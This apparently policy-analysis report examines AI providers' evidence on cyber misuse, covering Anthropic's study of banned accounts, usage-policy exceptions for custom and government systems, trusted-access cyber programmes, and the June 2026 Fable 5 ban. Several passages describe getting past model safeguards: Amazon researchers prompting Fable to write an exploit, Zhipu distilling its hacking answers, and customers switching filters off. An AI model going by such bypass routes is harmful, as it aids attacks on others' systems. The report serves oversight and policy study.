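Anthropic's largest published study of banned users covers cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards had flagged some, and Anthropic's threat investigators had found others. Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts than these in that period. The researchers chose the 832 because they had enough detail about each to classify what its owner had done.

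For each account they wrote a summary of the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use. This produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, combining three things:

- how threatening the user appeared to be
- how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for
- how much impact the activity had, or could have had

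The researchers added these parts together, whereas a traditional risk formula multiplies them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim, because a zero for any part makes the whole score zero. Adding still gives that user a substantial score. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the scores measure how worrying an account was, not how much damage its owner did.

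The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most users still prepared attacks with Claude, and 560 of the 832 used it to write malware, but more of them than before were getting help with work inside networks they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues took the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they accepted that better detection may explain part of it. There are at least two other possible explanations. Claude improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same requests might have scored higher by the end. The rise could also come from a change in which accounts ended up in the study. Suppose the first half had 134 accounts rated medium-risk or higher and 266 rated low-risk. If the second half also had 134 medium-risk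 or higher but only 105 low-risk, the share rated medium-risk or higher would still go from 33.5% to 56%, with no increase in the number of dangerous users. The published analysis gives percentages for each half but not the number of accounts behind them, so readers can't rule this out.

It is also weak evidence of whether the safeguards were getting better or worse. All 832 users had received enough help, or at least tried hard enough, to leave a detailed record before Anthropic banned them. A ban prevents only later harm, and the highest-scoring user's spying campaign had already broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries when Anthropic disrupted it in late 2025.

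The way people reached Claude made no measurable difference to their risk. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had "statistically indistinguishable risk profiles".

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only about 165 accounts never used Claude Code, and they were split among other ways of using Claude, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary customers use Claude Code, and hackers would probably favor a coding tool anyway.

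More importantly, the risk scores draw on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and the API, and these interfaces don't correspond to channels in the sense used here. A student with a personal subscription and an engineer at a bank could both be using Claude Code, and the study doesn't separate accounts by type of contract. It also makes no comparison with government systems or other custom deployments. The finding therefore doesn't show how often bespoke customers misuse Claude compared with the public.

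### Why ban counts are a poor measure

The number of bans depends on how many people misuse a service and what share of them the provider catches. If 10,000 people misuse a chatbot and the provider catches 2% of them, it bans 200. If 8,000 people misuse it the next year and the provider catches 5%, it bans 400, so bans double even though the number of people misusing the chatbot has fallen by a fifth.

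One person can also use many accounts. A man in Bangladesh whom Anthropic caught producing fake political news had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and another operator was back within days of a ban in May 2026. The same person can appear in two companies' totals. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda campaign after OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service, apparently after an earlier removal. Adding up both companies' bans would count that campaign twice, and comparing them would mostly show which company searches harder for misuse.

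A better method would be to take random samples of ordinary traffic at regular intervals, have reviewers judge them by the same standard each time, and see whether the share of misuse changes. AI Forensics could do roughly this with Grok's public posts, but only the provider can do it with private chats. Anthropic came a little closer to this in biology when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One search can't show a trend, but outsiders would learn more from repeated searches than from another total of banned accounts.

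### Claude's most heavily guarded models

If strong safeguards work, there should be less misuse on the models that have them. Anthropic reported that every cyber operation in its September study used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. It said it had found no malicious cyber activity on the Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it.

The simplest alternative explanation is that attackers had little time to use them. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026, so it was available for less than three of the nine months in the study. Mythos was open only to approved organisations, so a lack of attacks using it isn't surprising. Investigations also take time, so Anthropic might not yet have discovered misuse from July or August.

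Many attackers may not have needed a stronger model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* made this point about the surveillance cases, all of which also involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. An attacker who pays for each request has a reason to choose a cheaper model if it is capable enough, although price matters little to one using a stolen key.

How much the finding proves depends on how many cases Anthropic checked. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable handled a tenth of Claude's traffic once it was on sale, and that attackers used it in the same proportion as everyone else. The September study describes about six main cyber operations over nine months. Only about 0.2 of them would then have involved Fable even if its safeguards did nothing, so finding none would be no surprise. If Anthropic instead checked all its cyber bans, the previous year's rate of 832 well-documented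 accounts would imply about 208 in three months, including about 21 on Fable, and finding none would be hard to put down to chance. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which it did.

Anthropic retains Fable traffic by default, which should make misuse easier to detect than on a model with shorter retention. But the people best able to get past the strongest safeguards may also be the best at hiding their misuse.

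Better evidence comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by collecting its answers as training data. This appears to be the one exception to Anthropic's statement that none of the misuse in its study, cyber or otherwise, involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic reported that its cyber safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu stopped trying. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Opus 4.6 is also an Anthropic model, so in this case Fable's safeguards protected Fable but moved part of the misuse to a less guarded model at the same company.

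## How do usage policies treat custom systems?

The public usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all cover custom systems unless the provider agrees otherwise. By default, a bank that fine-tunes a model or an army that runs one on a private network must follow the same prohibitions as someone using a free app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve the right to make exceptions, and none promises to publish them. Anyone can therefore look up the default rules, but usually not the rules for a particular agency.

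Policies and contracts are evidence of what providers forbid and what powers they keep, but not of how often they use those powers or how much misuse happens under an exception.

### The default rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* expressly covers people who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers, as well as the end users of other firms' products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, apply to any use of its services. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services covers every application customers build with them. AWS's AI policy (2025) extends to the models AWS resells for other developers.

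Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a short list of banned uses, including tracking people without their consent. Google includes the list in its contracts for air-gapped systems "as may be updated from time to time", so customers must follow changes posted online even though these systems have no internet connection.

| Provider | Covers custom and fine-tuned systems? | Who can make an exception, and on what test? | Are exceptions published? | Must customers hold their users to the rules? | Response to a breach |
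|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, including through clouds and resellers | Anthropic, for governments, if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate | A general clause and a 2024 summary | Yes | Warning, slower access, suspension, termination |
| OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI, case by case, weighing the partner, use, safeguards and commitments | General principles and parts of one military contract | Yes | Suspension of a user or the whole customer, termination |
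| Google | Yes, even when air-gapped | Google, on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or if public benefit outweighs harm | Only the test | Yes, in the air-gapped terms | Suspension or termination, for some breaches on suspicion alone |
| Microsoft | Yes | The code lists exceptions; one depends on Microsoft approving changed filters or monitoring | Those in the code | Yes | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |
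| AWS | Yes, including other developers' models | No exception clause in its AI policy; a developer may make exceptions for its own model | None | Yes | Requests for information, removal of content, suspension |

All five make customers responsible for their own users to some degree. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer must not let its end users break OpenAI's policies and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If a fraudster abuses a shop's chatbot, OpenAI can ask the shop to suspend that user, and can suspend the user itself if the shop is slow. OpenAI put the same restriction in an agreement for US government buyers, so an agency would also need a specific exception to do what the policies forbid.

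The penalties for a breach are mostly commercial. OpenAI can end the contract if a customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of written notice, and the customer then owes any minimum spending it had committed to. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the agreement. AWS (2021) can disable content that breaks its general rules, but it may consider a customer's ability and willingness to comply when deciding whether the customer has broken them. A large company with a compliance department would presumably be judged favorably on both.

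Providers can use these powers only if they learn of the breach. On AWS's Bedrock service, customers accept Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its policy, and can ask for information to verify the customer's identity and use of Claude. But AWS doesn't share the traffic it stores, and it bars model developers from accessing models that customers have customised. AWS says it makes its own enquiries by writing to the email address on the account, and may suspend customers who don't reply. AWS therefore holds most of the evidence Anthropic would need to justify a suspension.

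Google's air-gapped terms are stricter about some breaches than others. Google can suspend a customer immediately on suspicion of using outputs to build a similar model or offering the service to under-18s. That clause doesn't mention the uses on the prohibited list, such as covert tracking, so Google has to rely on the main contract for those.

### How OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS handle exceptions

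OpenAI has moved between approving uses in advance and monitoring them afterwards. Until November 2022 it required developers to register their applications, then it switched to watching for violations. Its November 2026 policy again requires advance approval, both for customers with any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use and for businesses that give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary app with a model inside doesn't count as direct access.

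OpenAI can also lift some of its prohibitions for a particular partner. It considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, what safeguards apply and what the partner promises. Each exception covers only that partner, that use and those conditions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out the principles the company applies to security agencies, including under existing contracts such as the one with the US Department of War. OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. But the principles allow much that its public policy bans. The public policy forbids using OpenAI's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", while the principles allow offensive military operations within limits and subject systems that help select targets to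 closer scrutiny rather than banning them.

Google's test for exceptions is the loosest of the five. Google can allow a prohibited use for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which introduced this language, mentioned educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work, but the policy's wording isn't limited to those fields and can apply to any prohibition. A documentary about extremist propaganda would easily qualify, and a ministry's surveillance programme could too if Google thought the public benefit large enough.

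Microsoft includes exceptions in its public code of conduct itself. It bans customers from inferring sensitive information about people without their consent, but allows lawful use by police, governments and courts under judicial oversight in a country with an independent judiciary. Any customer may also produce prohibited content to test or improve safety systems, as long as the results stay in-house. Other bans, such as the one on facial recognition for US state and local police, have no exception.

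AWS's AI policy has no exception clause, and a customer on Bedrock must also meet the model developer's terms. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* advises public bodies that some developers' restrictions are absolute, while others have an approval or exception process. A police force that wanted an exception for Claude would need a signed agreement with Anthropic, because changes to Anthropic's Bedrock terms, apart from its own updates, take effect only in writing signed by both sides.

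### Anthropic's clause for governments

Anthropic's policy allows contracts with certain government customers that tailor its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" (the powers the law gives it). For example, a counter-intelligence service with legal power to read foreign spies' messages could ask Anthropic to relax its ban on tracking people through their communications, though a tax office would struggle to justify the same request.

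Even if an agency has the right mission and powers, Anthropic must also judge that the contract's limits and the safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the harms its policy is meant to prevent. It could therefore turn down an agency whose plans were legal. But Anthropic makes that judgment alone, and the clause doesn't identify any restriction that Anthropic can never relax. The clause also covers only governments, so a private contractor doing the same work on its own account has no equivalent route in the policy.

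The best public example of an exception to a usage policy dates from 2024, when Anthropic was making two Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through AWS. It said it had written contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. All its other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

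Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a low tier on its scale of how dangerous a model might be. The government clause in the current policy has no such limit, although individual contracts may have one.

The 2024 announcement gave outsiders a reasonable but incomplete idea of what had changed. It described the purposes Anthropic would allow but didn't specify which prohibitions it had lifted. For example, an analyst pursuing a trafficking ring would probably need to compile profiles of named people and map their associates. Anthropic's current policy bans tracking people this way without their consent, even when the work uses only existing data. Readers of the announcement couldn't tell how much of this work the exceptions covered. A later section covers the subsequent public dispute over how far Anthropic should relax its limits for the US military.

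### Switching off Microsoft's filters

Microsoft's best-known custom arrangement changes the filters around a model but leaves the list of permitted uses the same. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, in late 2024 classifiers checked prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rated the severity of anything they found as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they blocked content rated medium or high.

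Any customer could make the filter stricter, by also blocking low-severity material, or looser, by blocking only high-severity material. Medium-severity violent content could therefore get through without Microsoft's approval. Customers did need approval to turn a filter off completely or to use "annotate only", which let everything through but labeled whatever the filter would have caught. The second setting would suit a company that moderates online comments, since it needs to see the abuse and know how bad it is.

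Microsoft kept the same basic division in 2026. All customers can adjust the severity threshold, but those who want filters partly or fully off must submit a form. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet "additional requirements" that Microsoft's public page doesn't list. Changing abuse monitoring requires a separate form, and the criteria for turning it off are stricter for some advanced models.

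The eligibility rule depends partly on customers' size, which is a crude guide to how far Microsoft should trust them. A large retailer is more likely to have an account manager than a small crisis charity, but a charity that reads messages from suicidal people has a more obvious reason to want the self-harm filter off. One advantage of the rule is that account staff are more likely to know what a customer does and to notice if its application makes no sense. The rule was stricter in 2024, when only managed customers could apply and Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones.

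Switching off the filters on a custom system removes only one control. The model can still refuse requests, and the code of conduct still applies.

### Permission, safeguards and responsibility

Three changes that a provider might make for a custom customer are easy to confuse:

- *A change in permitted purpose* allows the customer to do something the public policy forbids. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for intelligence analysis are an example.
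- *A change in technical safeguards* makes the system less likely to block the customer. Microsoft's filter approvals do this, and so do the Anthropic programmes through which security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards.
- *A change in responsibility* decides who pays, or who answers to a regulator, when something goes wrong.

A customer can get one of these changes without the others. Anthropic's published usage policy already allows people to test the security of systems they own or have the owner's permission to test. But its classifiers may still block this work, so Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to researchers it has verified. Conversely, an agency could have a signed exception for intelligence analysis and still find that the model refuses to help. AWS tells customers to check first that the developer permits the use, and then to test whether the model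 will do it.

A usage policy can make misuse a breach of contract, but unlike a classifier, it can't block a request. OpenAI used this distinction to defend its Pentagon agreement. It said other companies had reduced or removed their safety guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

Microsoft's code blurs the distinction in one place. It forbids customers to identify people from their faces or voices, except "to the extent" that Microsoft has approved them for modified filtering or monitoring. On a broad reading, a company allowed to turn off its hate-speech filter so it can moderate comments could also identify people by their faces. The words "to the extent" may limit the permission to what Microsoft approved, but the rule would be clearer if Microsoft approved identification separately from changes to filtering or monitoring.

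Responsibility usually moves to the customer when safeguards are removed. If a customer disables OpenAI's safety features, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the company's promise to cover the customer against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. AWS withdraws similar protection if the infringement wouldn't have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. These terms give customers a reason to avoid infringement, but they do little to discourage a customer from using a model to stalk or persecute people, because the lost protection covered only intellectual property claims.

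The effect on misuse depends on which change the provider makes. Wider permissions let an approved customer do harm without breaking its contract, which adds to N in the earlier formula, the harm that exists only because of the looser custom terms. Weaker safeguards also help intruders, because someone who steals a login for an account with its filters off gets an unfiltered system despite having no rights under the contract. Shifting responsibility to the customer doesn't change what the system can do, so it can reduce misuse only by deterring the customer.

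### What EU law adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates custom systems as well as public ones, but it doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor working on a defence system as well as a ministry.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies when an army lends its system to the police for ordinary investigations, or when someone markets a system for both military and civilian work. The Act also covers ordinary policing. Since February 2025 it has banned predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, and it has restricted the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Microsoft designed its code partly to align with the Act, and the code has a similar ban on crime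 prediction.

Someone who customises a system can also take on its maker's legal duties. Under Article 25, a customer becomes the *provider* of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
2. makes a substantial change to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards
3. changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

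An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would fall under the last of these. The original provider would no longer be that system's legal provider, but would normally have to give the employer information and technical help. The original provider can avoid handing over documentation if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A ban in a public usage policy could therefore protect the provider legally as well as discourage misuse.

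These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 25 doesn't yet impose duties on the employer in December 2026.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, such as documenting the models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a customer that modifies one of these models should itself become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful models, which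 the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others. The guidelines aren't binding, but they indicate how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that level. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training text. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. A customer that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use about:

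> 6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

The threshold would be 10^25, more than 160,000 times as much. The customer could put its entire archive of emails and reports through the model without becoming the provider.

The threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses excessive paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A customer could weaken a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, as a later section discusses, and still be far below the threshold for these provider duties.

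### Can the public rely on public rules?

Critics can argue that unpublished exceptions make the public rules unreliable. OpenAI's principles leave open the possibility that an army uses its services to help select targets, even though someone who reads the company's ban on using them for weapons might reasonably conclude that none does. The problem is worse for people against whom the services might be used. A journalist who fears surveillance can look up the default prohibition, but can't find out whether the agency watching her has an exception to it.

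The providers' best reply is that one rule can't fit every lawful mandate. Anthropic bans using Claude to monitor people in law enforcement investigations, which is sensible for customers it knows little about. If the ban applied to every government, it would stop an agency from using Claude to find a trafficker a court had authorised it to track. Separate terms let Anthropic help the agency without relaxing the rule for stalkers and private spies.

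That is a good argument for making exceptions, but not for keeping all of them private. Secrecy is justified in some cases, since naming an agency and describing its work could warn the people it is investigating, but it's much harder to see how a general description would do so. Microsoft publishes the conditions under which courts and police may infer sensitive information, and Anthropic published a summary of its intelligence exceptions in 2024. AWS requires law enforcement agencies that use its face comparison feature in criminal investigations to publicly describe how they use facial recognition and what safeguards they have.

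OpenAI compares its decisions on security work to the "case law" of a common law system. It plans to document them and share the lessons internally, which should help staff treat similar customers alike. But courts generally publish their judgments, so outsiders can compare cases and object when a judge departs from precedent. OpenAI has promised to communicate changes to its principles, but it has not promised to publish the decisions behind them.

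A provider could also publish the prohibitions it had lifted, the kind of agency and purpose involved, and the safeguards it required in return, without naming any customer. Outsiders still couldn't verify what an agency did with its exception, but they would know which prohibitions no longer applied to everyone.

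## Does vetting customers make it safe to give them less restricted models?

Offering a less restricted model only to vetted customers is safer than offering it without checks, though probably riskier than refusing everyone. How much risk remains is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic both started trusted access programmes for cybersecurity in 2026, but their programme pages don't report a misuse rate for approved customers.

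In cybersecurity, a *vulnerability* is a flaw that could let someone break into a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that filters struggle with requests like "find vulnerabilities in my code" because the same words could come from a programmer fixing the flaws or from someone planning a break-in. The provider therefore checks the customer instead of the request.

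### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals prove who they are with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, 2026). In return, the safeguards interrupt their security work less often. Members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

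In April OpenAI added higher tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see what customers were doing, for example under zero data retention.

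GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.
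- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. It declined to run the exploit against a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the live website, and tested it on a local server.

Nothing in the last request showed that the user owned the website. OpenAI says it still blocks credential theft, techniques for avoiding detection, malware deployment, and attacks on other people's systems. But you can't tell from a web address who has permission to attack the site, so the ban on these attacks depends heavily on the customer's honesty and on any limits OpenAI agreed with the customer beforehand.

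In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, for customers who need to build and test exploits. OpenAI tested how often each version answered requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of them, the Daybreak Blue version 2%, and the public version 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

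Joining the lower tier changes almost nothing on the riskiest requests, and most of the added risk comes from Red. Concentrating the added risk there seems sensible because OpenAI approves Red customers separately.

OpenAI also protects members' accounts more strictly than ordinary ones. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that is stored on a physical device and that a fake login page can't capture. Members without one drop back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This should prevent many account takeovers, but not misuse by the members themselves.

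OpenAI evidently doesn't consider vetting enough for every model. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI blocked exploit creation at launch and planned to open more advanced uses to Daybreak members later. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now mentions a GPT-6 Cyber model.

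### Anthropic's narrower route

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026) through Project Glasswing. The first partners built or maintained software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

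Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail. *Red teaming* here means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

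| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Also accreditation, certified staff or proof of past work |
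| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Also authority to test such systems; the US government helps with the review |

Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", a rule that will mostly catch careless attackers.

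Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove a firm that goes ahead without it. In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Anthropic's usage policy, though, lets it loosen restrictions for governments themselves.

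Anthropic can also limit the damage from failed vetting by controlling how customers use the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when users can give the model instructions directly. In August the company started running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. As with Google's celebrity service, a dishonest customer gets a limited product, but the limit is weaker here because a list of flaws is also useful to someone planning to attack the same code.

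### What the checks establish

Both companies can establish an individual's identity fairly well. Anthropic requires more proof about employers than OpenAI does, at least in its upper tiers. A company's own red team must document its security programme, name its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI asks organisations about their security abilities, their intended work and the account they will use.

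Purpose is harder to check because applicants to both programmes describe their own plans. Anthropic also relies on applicants to attest to many of their security controls, such as background checks on staff. Evidence of past work helps, since a firm with an accreditation and satisfied clients probably does what it says. But this evidence is about the firm, and a single employee could still use the firm's access to break into an ex-partner's phone.

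Neither company can check how a customer behaves until after admitting it. Anthropic therefore generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, though some are allowed zero data retention. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees a breach.

Identity checks can be useful even though they don't prove intent. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have found that harder if each account had needed a different passport. OpenAI says its own checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

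### How much misuse gets through?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't state on their programme pages how many applicants they reject, how many members they remove, or how many members misuse the models. A removal rate would have the same weakness as ban counts, because it depends on how much misuse the provider catches.

To see why the rate matters, suppose 100 would-be attackers apply for the most permissive model, and each sends 100 advanced requests. Suppose also that, as in OpenAI's test, the models answer 95% of such requests from vetted customers and 1.5% from the public.

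| Policy | Attackers with the permissive model | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone on the public model | 0 | 150 |
| Vet applicants and reject 90 of the 100 | 10 | 1,085 |
| Give everyone the permissive model | 100 | 9,500 |

Vetting that stops nine in ten attackers cuts the number of answers attackers get by 89% compared with an open release, but they still get seven times as many as they would if everyone stayed on the public model. If vetting stopped 99 of the 100, attackers would still get about 244 answers. The answers beyond what they would get from the public model add to N, the new harm in the earlier formula.

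The example leaves out monitoring, which might catch some of the ten attackers early, and rival models, which might have given them the same help anyway. It also leaves out people who gain access without applying. A later section covers unauthorised access to Mythos.

### What the defenders found

The main argument for accepting this risk is that vetted defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. The largest published count comes from Glasswing, whose roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in its first month or so, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

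Independent reviewers haven't publicly checked that total, and Anthropic withheld most of the details so that attackers couldn't use them. Better-checked figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were often too high.

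Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and users install it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

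Those figures probably understate the progress. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reported flaws may not be real, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Even so, people are fixing flaws much more slowly than the models find them, and several volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for expecting people to trust it without the details.

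The counts also include flaws that people would have found anyway. Some evidence on this comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Publicly sold models are useful too. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code.

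A fair test of restricted access would run a public model and Mythos over the same code with the same budget, then count the serious flaws that only Mythos found and that developers fixed. Anthropic's update includes no such test of its partners' code. The Firefox result suggests that the restricted model added something substantial, but the total of 10,000 doesn't measure how much.

### When the US government chose the customers

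In June 2026 the US government briefly took over part of the vetting. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models before release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both.

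The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when the company repeated the work. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

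Within two days of the ban, 54 security professionals had signed an open letter opposing it, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders while similar abilities remained available elsewhere (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). One signatory, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose.

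On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration had approved about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

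The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, although it was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. For those few days, the government treated known customers using a model with weaker safeguards as a smaller risk than unknown customers using one with stronger safeguards.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding more often. OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

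This episode is poor evidence on whether approved lists reduce misuse, because Fable was offline for less than three weeks and attackers could use other models in the meantime. It does show that a provider needs to collect the right information before a restriction takes effect. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, it could have kept serving many of them.

### Who gets left out?

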